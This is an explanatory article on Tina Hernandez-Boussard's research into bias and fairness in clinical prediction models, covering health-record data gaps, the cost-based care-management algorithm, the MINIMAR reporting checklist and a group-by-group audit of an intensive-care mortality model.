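# Tina Hernandez-Boussard's research on bias and fairness in clinical AI and health data

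## How patient records can make a clinical algorithm unfair

Tina Hernandez-Boussard is a professor of medicine and biomedical data science at Stanford University. She studies how patient records can make clinical algorithms serve some groups of patients worse than others. Most of this work concerns clinical prediction models, which use recorded data to estimate a patient's risk of an outcome such as death in hospital. She and her colleagues have reviewed what published studies disclose about their patients and measured how well models perform for different groups. She has also co-written proposals for developers and health systems.

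Hernandez-Boussard trained in epidemiology and computational biology. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Tina Hernandez-Boussard* page lists a master's in public health from Yale (1993) and a doctorate from Université Claude Bernard Lyon 1 (1999). Between the two degrees she worked as an epidemiologist in Europe, according to Stanford University's profile of her, *Not her first rodeo*. She joined Stanford in 1999 as a staff scientist building databases for gene expression analysis, then moved to the surgery department to make computational tools from clinical data. According to the profile, she was among the first data scientists to train models on health records. Her current posts include associate dean of research and director of faculty development in biomedical informatics, according to the Stanford Center for Digital Health's *Tina Hernandez-Boussard* page.

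### Health records as training data

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital file that a clinic or hospital keeps on a patient. Perets, Stagno and colleagues (2024), in *Inherent Bias in Electronic Health Records*, list its usual contents as demographics, progress notes, diagnoses, medications, vital signs, past history, immunizations, laboratory results and radiology reports. Staff enter this information to treat the patient and bill for the treatment. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, a 2025 paper for epidemiologists, also notes that routine records serve patient management and that researchers who reuse them have little influence over how the data are collected.

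A patient record contains an entry only if the patient came in and a clinician decided to measure, prescribe or write down something. A blank may mean the patient was well, she could not get an appointment, or nobody ordered the test. In a purpose-built study, researchers would instead decide beforehand whom to enroll and what to measure in everyone.

Developers build a prediction model from training data, the records of past patients whose outcomes are known. They choose which patients to include, which recorded values to use as inputs, and which later event or quantity the model should predict (the "label"). A program then adjusts the model's weights until its predictions are as close as possible to the labels on average across all the patients. The finished model takes the same inputs for a new patient and estimates the label.

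That average can hide a high error rate in a small group. The overall error rate is the sum of *p* × *e* over all groups, where *p* is a group's share of the patients and *e* is the model's error rate in that group. If the model errs on 30% of patients in a group that makes up 5% of the data, and on 10% of everyone else, its overall error rate is 11%. Halving the small group's errors would lower the overall rate by only 0.75 percentage points, so training puts little weight on those errors, and a developer watching the total has little reason to fix them.

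### Scarce patients, missing entries and unequal care

Hernandez-Boussard grew up in Bishop, a small town in rural California, in a family without medical insurance. She recalls seeing a doctor only twice in her childhood. A child with so few visits leaves almost no data for a model to learn from. *Supporting long-term condition management*, a 2024 paper on building models from health records, describes a similar problem among poorer patients and ethnic minorities, who are less likely to have one regular place of care and more likely to rely on emergency departments.

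The choice of hospital narrows the data further. In *Bias at Warp Speed*, Röösli, Rice and Hernandez-Boussard (2020) objected that developers were building COVID-19 models at affluent academic health systems whose patients did not represent the US population. They cited a systematic review that rated all 66 COVID-19 prediction models it screened at high or unclear risk of bias. Unrepresentative samples were among the most common faults. When the data include few patients from a group, a few unusual cases can skew the model's estimates for everyone in that group. In the Stanford profile, Hernandez-Boussard gives the example of a model that uses Latinx identity as an input but was trained on very few Latinx patients.

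However, having few patients from a group in the data does not fully explain why a model predicts worse for that group. In *Peeking into a black box*, Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard (2022) audited an intensive-care model and found that its predictions were markedly worse for Black patients. The gap was less pronounced for Asian and Hispanic patients, even though there were also few of them.

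Other patients are in the data, but their records lack reliable information on race, ethnicity or income. Some clinics ask patients for their race or ethnicity, while in others a clinician fills in the field, and errors and blanks are common. Researchers often have to use insurance type as a rough stand-in for income. Without reliable entries, nobody can work out how a model performs for each group. Hernandez-Boussard has worked on the same gap in published research through a review of 164 studies and MINIMAR, a 2020 list of what a paper on a medical model should disclose.

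Missing clinical data can make an algorithm's predictions less accurate. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, a 2026 review, describes asthma models whose balanced error rate was 1.35 times as high for children in the lowest socioeconomic quartile as for better-off children. The review attributes this partly to missing records, as relevant records were missing for 41% of the poorer children and 24% of the others. If developers then keep only patients with complete records, they may remove some groups more than others, an effect that Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues (2025) investigated in *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records*. Developers may also use race in place of a missing variable. One childbirth risk calculator counted being Black as a risk factor when the real one, chronic hypertension,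 was absent from the data.

A model trained on complete records of a well-represented population can still be unfair if clinicians treated the patients unequally. Röösli and colleagues give pain relief as an example. Several studies have found that clinicians gave painkillers for acute pain less often to non-White patients than to White ones, and that the gap was widest for complaints that are hard to measure, such as migraine or back pain. Pain News Network's *Racial Myths About Pain Are Embedded in Artificial Intelligence* reports on a study of US emergency visits between 2007 and 2011, in which Black patients received opioids at about half the rate of White patients for complaints such as back and abdominal pain. A model trained on such visits to suggest what a clinician would prescribe would suggest less for Black patients. It would still score well in testing, because the test records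 come from the same clinicians. Training it on more of these records would only make it reproduce the pattern more exactly.

Perets and colleagues warn that a difference between groups does not by itself establish bias, and they excluded 45 studies from their review for showing only a difference. The difference in prescribing rates does not show whether doctors undertreated Black patients, gave White patients opioids too freely, or both, but the model inherits it in any of these cases.

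Language models have since given mixed results on pain. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *All Too Human* (2024) reports that human trainees and AI models gave similar pain ratings in an experiment, and that both underrated Black patients' pain relative to White patients'. Gemini Pro's answers reflected false beliefs about race at a rate of 24%, compared with 12% for the trainees and 9% for GPT-4. Newer systems have replaced both models. Healthcare IT News' *AI may help improve equity in pain treatment, MGB study shows* covers work at the Mass General Brigham hospital group suggesting that language models might help offset clinicians' bias. Inherited bias in this area may therefore depend a good deal on the model and the task.

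### A model that predicted cost

A developer can also train a model on the wrong quantity. Hernandez-Boussard's papers take their example of this from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which she did not co-author. That study examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. She and her co-authors cited the result in their 2020 commentary, and they describe their 2022 audit, which tested a different model, as building on it.

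The algorithm came from the company Optum, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *The algorithms used to calculate Covid-19 risk might be prone to bias* (2020). By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this kind to roughly 200 million people a year. Its scores helped select patients for "high-risk care management" programs, which give people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for enrollment, while a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it.

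Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health, a combination that outside researchers rarely get for a commercial product. Their main sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year, and health systems read the score as a measure of need.

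The score predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The problem was that Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses.

Take two patients who are equally ill, one White and one Black, and suppose that the White patient's care will cost $10,000 next year. At the average gap, the Black patient's care will cost $8,199. A model that predicts cost perfectly has to give the Black patient the lower score. Writing *R* for the score, *C* for cost and *H* for illness, the study found that:

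- E[*C* | *R*, Black] ≈ E[*C* | *R*, White]: at a given score, expected costs were about equal.
- E[*H* | *R*, Black] > E[*H* | *R*, White]: at the same score, Black patients were sicker.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients in the sample cost more overall ($8,442 a year against $7,540), but they were considerably sicker. They cost less only when compared with White patients who were similarly ill.

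Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the gap in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers that go with poverty, such as transport and the demands of work or child care, and to the relationship between patients and doctors. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, in which patients with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, a pattern consistent with poorer access to care.

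Leaving race out of the inputs did not help, because past costs and procedures already reflected the difference in care. Röösli and colleagues gave the same warning about COVID-19 models in 2020. The 2025 paper *Bias in vital signs?* reports that models can also predict a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

Obermeyer and colleagues tested how much the label mattered by training three new models in the same way, changing only what each one predicted. They then looked at the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

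| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients as a share of the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black, and made the algorithm modestly worse at finding expensive patients. These results are a better guide to what a new label can achieve than the study's best-known figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5% in the Black share of patients whom the original algorithm selected automatically. That figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses,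 information that no model has in advance.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Hernandez-Boussard spoke on a 2025 panel whose takeaway, according to her research group's *Lab News* page at Stanford Medicine, was "AI doesn't create bias. It learns ours." That fits the pain example better than this one, in which identical records produced very different lists of patients depending on a choice the developers made.

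### Presence, performance and fair use

A model may not work equally well for every group in its data, and even one that does can be used unfairly. Studies of published papers mostly cover whether groups are present in the data, while audits measure how well models work for them. To judge whether a model is used fairly, researchers also need to know what health systems did with its scores and what happened to the patients.

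The cost algorithm's forecasts were accurate for Black patients, so its training data probably included more than a few of them. But using those forecasts to decide who received extra care put Black patients at a disadvantage.

"Working equally well" can also mean several things. Röösli and colleagues adopt a scheme that sorts formal definitions of fairness into three classes: the model does not use protected attributes such as race; it performs equally well across groups on a chosen measure of accuracy; or its predicted risks match observed outcomes equally well in each group (calibration). The cost algorithm did not use race, and it was well calibrated for cost but badly calibrated for illness.

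No model can be expected to pass every fairness test. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, describe a mathematical result showing that calibration and equal error rates cannot both hold across groups, except in special cases such as perfect prediction or an outcome equally common in every group. Somebody therefore has to decide which errors matter most, for example whether missing a patient who needs a nurse's help is worse than offering help to someone who could manage without it. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* (2026) notes that the consequences of errors differ from one clinical context to another.

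An algorithm's effect also depends on how people use its scores. Doctors at the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied could have corrected for the algorithm's bias, since they saw further information about patients above the 55th percentile. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients had been drawn at random within each band of scores, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

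## What published studies disclose about their patients

A doctor reading about a new prediction model cannot see the patient records behind it, so she has only the paper to tell her whether the developers trained the model on patients like hers. In the review *Reporting of demographic data and representativeness in machine learning models* (2020), Bozkurt, Cahan, senior author Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues counted how many papers gave enough information to judge this.

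The team searched PubMed, an index of medical research, for papers from 2015 to 2019 that applied machine learning to EHR data to improve clinical decisions, and reviewed 164 studies. Of these, 64% did not report the patients' race or ethnicity, 92% did not report their socioeconomic status, 24% omitted gender and 21% omitted age. Authors who described their patients often did not say whether the model used these characteristics as inputs, so readers could not tell whether a patient's race would change her predicted risk.

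Only 12% of the models had been externally validated, meaning tested on patients from an institution other than the one that supplied the training data. A hospital could in principle run that test on its own patients, but researchers had released the code for only 17% of the studies.

Bozkurt and colleagues also compared the patients in these studies with the US population. The studies had higher proportions of White and Black patients and a lower proportion of Hispanic patients. This comparison covers at most 36% of the studies, or about 59 papers, because the others didn't report race or ethnicity. The US population is also only a rough standard, because representativeness depends on how closely the training patients match the patients a hospital will use the model on. A dataset that matched the national average would still poorly represent the patients of a Texas border clinic that serves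 mostly Hispanic people.

Readers of nearly two-thirds of the papers could not tell whether the model worked equally well for everybody. The review cannot show that any of the 164 models was unfair, because a paper that never mentions race may still describe a model that works equally well for everybody, and its authors may have checked.

### The MINIMAR checklist

Hernandez-Boussard, Bozkurt and colleagues (2020) proposed a remedy in the same December 2020 issue of the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*. Their paper, *MINIMAR (MINimum Information for Medical AI Reporting)*, set out a 21-item checklist for authors. Medical researchers already had similar checklists, including a 25-item one for clinical trials and another for gene expression experiments.

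They argue that a new one is needed because developers now build models differently. Clinicians used to pick a model's inputs by hand, choosing variables they knew or suspected were related to the outcome. With machine learning, a program works out from the data which inputs matter, so a reader needs to know much more about the data.

The first of MINIMAR's four parts covers the study population and setting. Its four items are the population the patients came from, the kind of institution, the source of the data, and the rules for including or excluding patients. A reader can use these to trace how the developers got from their intended population to the records they used.

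The next five items are demographic: age, sex, race, ethnicity and socioeconomic status. They let a hospital compare the training patients with its own. Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts maternal deaths. They argue that before anyone applies it in a Black community, its training data must include a significant proportion of Black patients, along with risk factors that matter for them, such as sickle cell disease and high blood pressure.

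The largest part of MINIMAR has eight items on the model itself: its output, intended user, task, algorithm, inputs and training labels, how the developers split the data for training and testing, and how they handled missing values. These details help prevent people from misreading a score. MINIMAR cites the cost algorithm whose scores health systems took for a measure of need. If its developers had filled in MINIMAR, they would have listed cost as the output and health systems as the user, and a careful reader might have noticed the mismatch between cost and need.

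The last four items cover evaluation: how the developers tuned the model, how they tested it on their own data, whether they tested it elsewhere, and whether they share code and data. Other teams need this information to replicate the model or adapt it to local patients. If a hospital can't release records for privacy reasons, Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues want the researchers to publish at least the code.

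As a demonstration, they filled in the checklist for two existing models. One predicted pain after surgery, and the other predicted several hospital outcomes, including death and unplanned readmission. Some of the entries are below.

| Item | Postoperative pain model | Hospital-outcomes model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adults having elective surgery at a US academic hospital, except those who died there | Adults who spent at least 24 hours in either of two US academic hospitals |
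| Age | Mean 58.3 years | Median about 56 years |
| Sex | 73.0% female | 55.0% female |
| Race | White 69.0%, Black 3.1%, Asian 5.9% | Not provided |
| Ethnicity | Hispanic 13.2% | Not provided |
| Socioeconomic status | Private insurance 31.9%, Medicare 47.8%, Medicaid 11.7% | Not provided |
| Missing data | Replaced with the variable's median | Not provided |
| External validation | Not performed | Not performed |
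| Code and data | Code and sample data public | Code public, data not available |

A hospital with many Black patients can see that the pain model was trained on data from few Black patients, but it can't check this for the hospital-outcomes model. The insurance figures are only a limited guide to patients' incomes. Medicaid covers people on low incomes, but nearly half of the surgical patients had Medicare, which mainly covers people aged 65 and over, so their insurance indicates age more than income.

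The pain model could still be unfair despite full disclosure. It learned partly from pain scores in the EHR, so if staff recorded pain differently for different groups, the model learned that difference. Its developers also replaced missing values with the median across all patients, most of whom were White. MINIMAR has developers report such choices, but none of its 21 items covers performance by patient group, so developers could complete them all for a model that performs badly for one group.

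The four authors, all at Stanford, offered the list as a starting point for discussion. Röösli and colleagues recommended it in their 2022 audit of an intensive-care model. *Synthetic data, synthetic trust* (Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard, 2025) proposes disclosure rules for artificial patient records.

### Grading later studies

Reviewers now use MINIMAR to assess other researchers' papers. Huang, Tse and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Using Clinical Text in Pediatrics*, applied it to 40 studies from 2023 to 2025 that ran language models on children's clinical records. All 40 described the population, the data source and the model's output. Only 24 (60%) met the item on age, and 15 (37.5%) met the item on sex. Six (15%) reported race, six (15%) ethnicity and three (7.5%) socioeconomic status. Thirteen (32.5%) explained how they handled missing data.

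The figure for age is low for a field in which newborns and teenagers need very different care, and the true figure may be even lower. Elsewhere in the review, Huang and colleagues count only 19 studies (47.5%) that gave any age statistic, such as a mean or a range.

Only one of the 40 studies met every item, and it was also the only one that tested for bias across patient groups. Its first author, Yair Bannett, is also the review's senior author and acted as third reviewer when the two graders disagreed.

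Thirty-nine of the 40 studies met the standard for external validation, compared with 12% in the 2020 review. The difference probably has more to do with the type of model than with better research practices. Thirty of the studies tested a ready-made language model on patient records, which count as data from "another setting" almost by definition.

In *Improving Large Language Model Applications in the Medical and Nursing Domains*, Miao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) graded 67 studies of retrieval-augmented generation, a method in which a language model looks up relevant documents before it answers. The studies met 62.3% of the items overall, including 87.3% of those on model architecture and 89.2% of those on evaluation, but only 6.56% of those on demographics. Many were proofs of concept that used no real patient data, so they often had no patients to describe. The pediatric review is better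 evidence of poor reporting, because all of its studies used text from actual care.

The overall percentage can also be misleading, because only five of the 21 items concern demographics. A study that left all five blank and met the rest would still score 76%. Miao and colleagues also rated the same 67 studies on their own ten-point quality scale, and the average was 9.43.

Some reviewers assess reporting and risk of bias separately. *Machine Learning for Predicting Stroke Risk Stratification Using Multiomics Data*, a 2026 review, uses MINIMAR for reporting and PROBAST to judge the risk of bias in each study's participants, predictors, outcomes and analysis.

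In *Gender and racial bias unveiled*, Otokiti, Shih and Williams (2025) checked 390 studies of models meant to guide clinicians' decisions about patients and recorded whether each one reported the gender and racial make-up of its training data. They did not use MINIMAR. The table compares their results with those of the 2020 and pediatric reviews, showing the share of studies that did not report each characteristic.

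| Not reported | 164 EHR studies, 2015–2019 | 390 clinical studies worldwide | US studies among the 390 | 40 pediatric studies, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 64% (race or ethnicity) | 84% | 44% | 85% |
| Sex or gender | 24% | 31% | 23% | 62.5% |
| Age | 21% | Not counted | Not counted | 40% |
| Socioeconomic status | 92% | Not counted | Not counted | 92.5% |

The rise from 64% to 84% in the first row does not show that reporting of race got worse. Nearly a third of the studies that Otokiti and colleagues reviewed came from China, Taiwan and Hong Kong, where US racial categories are of little use. By their counts (which add up to 396 studies, not 390), about 93% of the studies from outside the United States gave no race, compared with 44% of US studies. The US figure is lower than the 2020 figure, but this is weak evidence of progress because the two reviews selected papers by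 different rules.

### Gaps in the records themselves

If a paper omits race but the hospital recorded it for nearly every patient, the authors can fix the omission by adding a row to a table, but they have a harder problem if nobody recorded it. In the data that Acitores Cortina and colleagues examined, race was unknown for 36% of patients at Cedars-Sinai, a large hospital in Los Angeles, and for 60% at Columbia University's medical center in New York.

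Race is missing for so many patients in the Columbia data that the racial breakdown depends heavily on whether they are counted. White patients make up 18% of all patients but 44% of those with a recorded race. For Black patients, the figures are 6% and 16%. Researchers could report either set of numbers under MINIMAR's item on race.

Leaving out patients with missing race or ethnicity data can do harm when the gaps are more common in some groups than others. *Assessing disparities through missing race and ethnicity data* (2024) describes this pattern in a registry of children with arthritis. At six centers, 29% of patients had no race on file and 31% had no ethnicity. When the centers tracked down missing entries, the patients whose data they found were more often Hispanic or of "Other" race than the patients whose data were originally complete.

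Researchers can also estimate missing race and ethnicity data. *Handling Missing Race and Ethnicity in an EHR-Based Study* (2026) compares four statistical methods on the records of 5,309 children with staph infections at two Atlanta hospitals. Using information about each child and neighborhood, the methods correctly identified race for 74% to 84% of the children in the test set and ethnicity for 87% to 91%. They were least accurate for Hispanic children and those in the "Other" category, groups that were also overrepresented among patients with missing data in the arthritis registry. Even recorded data may be unreliable. *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information* links health records to Census Bureau data and deals with patients whose recorded race differs between the two sources.

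Gaps elsewhere in the record can exclude patients from a study. Acitores Cortina and colleagues measured how filtering for complete data changes a cohort's racial make-up by applying 19 filters, one at a time, to four datasets covering about 12 million patients. Some filters required a single diagnosis or prescription on record, and others required from one week to six years of observation.

Several filters removed most of the patients. At Cedars-Sinai, requiring a medication record left 33% of patients, and requiring six years of observation left 18%. Of the 19 filters, 16 removed a significantly larger share of Black patients than of White patients there. At Columbia, American Indian and Alaska Native patients were the most affected of the known groups. In All of Us, a national research program that recruits volunteers from underrepresented groups, the filters left the racial make-up largely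 unchanged.

Filtering removed patients of unknown race at the highest rates in both hospitals. It can therefore make a paper look better documented, because fewer patients are missing race data, even though the remaining cohort is less representative of the hospital's patients.

The count of 16 filters is a poor guide to the size of the losses, because with millions of records even a very small difference is statistically significant. The team did not train models on the filtered data, so the effect on predictions is still unknown. They recommend that authors report the number of patients in each racial and ethnic group before and after filtering. Under MINIMAR, researchers report the selection rules and one set of demographic figures, which would not show whom the rules removed.

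Hernandez-Boussard's group ran into a similar difficulty in *Validation of the American Heart Association Predicting Risk of Cardiovascular Disease Events Equations* (Lewis, Bacong and colleagues, 2025), which tested a heart-risk calculator on 9,010 All of Us participants who had all the required inputs. Predicted rates of cardiovascular disease were 5.3 times the observed rates. The team thought this likely reflected differences in health between their participants and the people in the calculator's original data, particularly because they had excluded anyone without a kidney-function result. Doctors do not order that test routinely, so people who have a result probably differ from people who do not.

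Researchers need to measure whether patient groups are tested unequally rather than assume it. In *Potential source of bias in AI models*, Pradhan, Haug and colleagues (2025) studied 15,601 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, at a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. They examined who received a blood test for lactate, which doctors use to diagnose septic shock. After adjusting for severity of illness and other factors, they found that Black patients had slightly higher odds of a test on the first day than White patients (odds ratio 1.19, 95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.34). They found no clear difference for Asian or Hispanic patients, for women, or for patients with limited English. Over the whole stay, women had about 6% fewer lactate measurements than men, and there was no clear difference by race.

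This mostly negative result is some evidence against the idea that minority patients always have sparser records. However, it covers only one test in one hospital, and the team excluded patients of unknown race, whose records were the sparsest at Cedars-Sinai and Columbia.

Small differences in testing can still matter if developers handle missing results badly. By the second day, 60% of the sepsis patients had no lactate value. Developers commonly treat an unordered test as normal, which could make women look slightly healthier than they were. Pradhan and colleagues cite a 2017 review of 107 risk models built on health records, 49 of which did not account for missing data.

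One gap in a record can also cause another. Penn LDI's *New APHA Book Warns Social Systems Are Driving Deepening Health Inequities* describes University of Pennsylvania research which found that current methods underestimate how much incomplete records harm fairness. Those methods often ignore the links between events such as lab tests and diagnoses. For example, if nobody measures a patient's lactate, their septic shock may never be recorded as a diagnosis. A model trained on that record would lack the lactate value and learn from the wrong label. If it then predicted no septic shock, a test against the same record would count the mistake as a correct prediction.

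## Testing prediction models group by group

To find out how well a model works for a group of patients, researchers have to run it on those patients' records and compare its predictions with what happened. Röösli and colleagues did this in their 2022 audit of a model that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will die in the hospital. Another team had published the model in 2019 as a benchmark for comparing new methods. Several dozen research teams had since used the benchmark without reporting any fairness checks.

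The model is a neural network that uses 17 measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure, from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care. It does not use sex, ethnicity or insurance. Its developers trained it on MIMIC-III, a widely shared database of a Boston teaching hospital's intensive-care records from 2001 to 2012.

The audit had three stages. Röösli and colleagues first tested the model on Boston patients whose data the developers had held back from training. They then ran the same model on Stanford patients treated between 2014 and 2019, using Stanford's research database, STARR. Finally, they retrained it on Stanford data and tested it on Stanford patients whose data they had held back. At each stage they described the patients and measured performance overall and by sex, ethnicity and insurance type. They recommended reporting the results of each stage under a checklist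 such as MINIMAR.

The two hospitals had different patients and records. The patient died in about 13% of some 21,000 Boston stays, compared with 10% of 6,407 Stanford stays. White patients accounted for 71% of the Boston stays and 52% of the Stanford stays, and Black patients for 9.5% and 5.5%. Height was missing for 81% of stays in Boston but under 10% at Stanford. Another input, the time blood takes to return to a pressed fingertip, was missing for 98% of Boston stays and every Stanford stay.

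### High accuracy, few deaths flagged

The model estimates each patient's risk of death as a number between 0 and 1. Röösli and colleagues kept the original developers' threshold of 0.5, so the model flagged only patients whose estimated risk was 50% or more.

About 116 of every 1,000 stays in the Boston test ended in death. The model flagged 29 of these and missed 87, and it raised 18 false alarms. Its accuracy, the share of predictions that were correct, was 89.6%. A program that predicted survival for everyone would have been 88.4% accurate.

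| | Boston model in Boston | Boston model at Stanford | Retrained model at Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays ending in death | 11.6% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| Accuracy | 89.6% | 90.7% | 91.2% |
| Accuracy of predicting that nobody dies | 88.4% | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| Recall (share of deaths flagged) | 25.5% | 18.6% | 18.4% |
| Precision (share of flagged patients who died) | 61.8% | 65.8% | 78.3% |
| AUROC | 0.861 | 0.827 | 0.872 |
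| AUPRC | 0.499 | 0.408 | 0.500 |

Accuracy rose at Stanford even though the model flagged a smaller share of the deaths. Fewer Stanford patients died, so predictions of survival were more likely to be correct.

AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients, whatever the threshold. It is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing would score 0.5. The retrained model ranked Stanford patients about as well as the original had ranked Boston patients, yet its recall was lower, so poor ranking can't fully explain the low recall.

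The threshold probably explains much of it. Few patients in either hospital had a predicted risk above 50%. The model was also poorly calibrated at Stanford, where it predicted an average risk of 7.0% but 10.2% of stays ended in death. A lower threshold would have flagged more of the patients who died, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

AUPRC summarizes precision and recall across all thresholds. Its chance level equals the death rate, so the same score reflects different performance in populations with different death rates. The Boston score of 0.499 was 4.3 times chance and the Stanford score of 0.408 was 4.0 times chance, so the drop between the hospitals looks smaller after allowing for Stanford's lower death rate.

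Röösli and colleagues blamed the low recall on class imbalance, since the data had far more survivors than deaths. They tried retraining with SMOTE, a technique that creates artificial examples of the rarer outcome by blending real ones, but it did not help. *Tipping the Balance*, a later paper, compared three balancing methods, including SMOTE, on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients and also found no improvement in predictive performance.

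### Results for Black, Medicaid and Medicare patients

Röösli and colleagues first used AUROC and AUPRC to test whether the model performed equally well across groups (classification parity). Because death rates differed between groups, they treated a performance gap as evidence of unfairness only if the groups had similar death rates, or if the gap ran in the opposite direction from the one expected from their death rates.

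By this rule, the model's discrimination (its ability to tell patients who will die from those who won't) was worse for Black patients than for White patients at every stage. The comparison is cleanest at the second stage, because the death rates were close (9.3% for Black patients and 8.7% for White patients). After the model was retrained on Stanford data, it performed much worse for Black patients than for any other ethnic group.

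Patients on Medicaid got worse predictions than privately insured patients in the first and third stages. In Boston the two groups had almost identical death rates, 8.5% and 8.3%. The gap in prediction quality disappeared when the Boston model ran at Stanford, then returned after retraining. Predictions did not differ notably by sex in the first two stages and were somewhat better for women in the third.

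The results were different for calibration, which measures how closely predicted risk matches the actual death rate. The model underestimated the risk for Medicare patients in Boston, and did so by more at Stanford. If a hospital used these scores to allocate care, these mostly older patients might get less than they needed. For Black patients, the retrained model's average predicted risk was closer to the actual death rate than for any other ethnic group, even though the model was least accurate at ranking Black patients by risk.

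These two results are compatible because the group-by-group calibration test compared only averages, so overestimates for some patients could cancel underestimates for others. For example, if nine of 100 patients die and a model gives all 100 a risk of 9%, its average is exactly right, but a doctor can't use it to tell which patients are in more danger.

Röösli and colleagues also checked how many chronic illnesses patients had at each level of predicted risk, much as Obermeyer and colleagues had done for the cost algorithm. They could do this only with Stanford data, because MIMIC-III lacks patients' records from outside intensive care. At the same predicted risk, Medicare patients scored about one point higher on the Charlson index, a weighted count of serious conditions. Hispanic and Asian patients generally scored higher than Black and White patients. This test points to different ethnic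 groups than the AUROC comparison does. It is also weaker evidence here than in the cost study, because the model was meant to predict death in hospital, which also depends on the severity of the acute illness.

### How strong is the evidence?

The finding for Black patients at Stanford rests on only about 33 deaths, based on 354 stays and a death rate of 9.3%. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of fairness audits, points out that when comparing recall between two groups, the effective sample size is the number of patients with the outcome in the smaller group. A hospital can have thousands of patients from a group and still have too few deaths for this comparison.

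*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) cites early recommendations to test a model on at least 100 to 200 events. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.75 estimated from 33 deaths and 321 survivors has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.65 to 0.85. With an interval that wide, a large gap between groups could go undetected, or one could appear by chance.

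The third stage provides even weaker evidence because its test set included only some of those stays. If the team held back a fifth of them for testing, about 70 would be stays by Black patients. At the test set's death rate of 7.3%, only about five of those 70 would have ended in death. The interval would then run from roughly 0.5 to 1, so the striking result after retraining could easily be due to chance.

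The results agree across two hospitals, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the overall pattern. But they provide at most two independent checks, because the third stage reused patients from the second.

The rule for comparing groups also has a problem, because AUPRC tends to rise with the death rate. In Boston, White patients had a higher death rate than Black patients (11.3% against 9.7%). Röösli and colleagues argue that this should have put White patients at a disadvantage, yet the model scored better for them on both measures. For AUPRC, though, a higher death rate tends to be an advantage. Suppose a model catches half the deaths and raises false alarms for 5% of survivors in both groups. Its precision would be 56% at the White death rate and 52% at the Black one, although it works equally well for both. Part of the AUPRC gap in Boston is therefore to be expected from the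 death rates alone.

AUROC has no such built-in dependence, because it compares pairs of one death and one survivor, however many there are of each. Patients in groups with more deaths can still be harder to rank if they are more alike in how ill they are. In *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026), for example, the model's AUROC fell from 0.928 to 0.868 as the event rate rose from 26.5% to 59.9% across age bands. The interval for Hispanic and Latino patients was wide enough to include the estimates for every other ethnic group, and the study drew no conclusion about unequal performance.

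Röösli and colleagues acknowledge that class imbalance significantly limited their fairness tests, but maintain that the results are "statistically sound and meaningful". They also acknowledge that both hospitals are affluent academic centers, but argue that the distance between them and their different patient mixes make Stanford a good first test of whether the model generalizes. They accept that predicting death may have little clinical use in many settings, though they note that doctors looked for such tools to help with triage during the pandemic.

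The audit is a strong reason not to reuse this model without checking it first. Its evidence on how much worse the model performs for Black patients is only suggestive, and it does not show the cause. The authors call for more research into why the gap exists.

### Guidance on 32 performance measures

The 2022 audit urged journals to stop accepting papers that reported only accuracy or AUROC, and it favored AUPRC for rare outcomes. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster et al., *The Lancet Digital Health*, December 2025), a review Hernandez-Boussard co-wrote with 13 others, rejects part of this advice.

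The guidance assesses 32 measures against two requirements. First, a measure should be "proper", meaning that a model with the correct probabilities never has a worse expected score than a model with incorrect ones. Second, it should either describe statistical performance alone or correctly weigh the harms of different mistakes. Seventeen measures meet both requirements.

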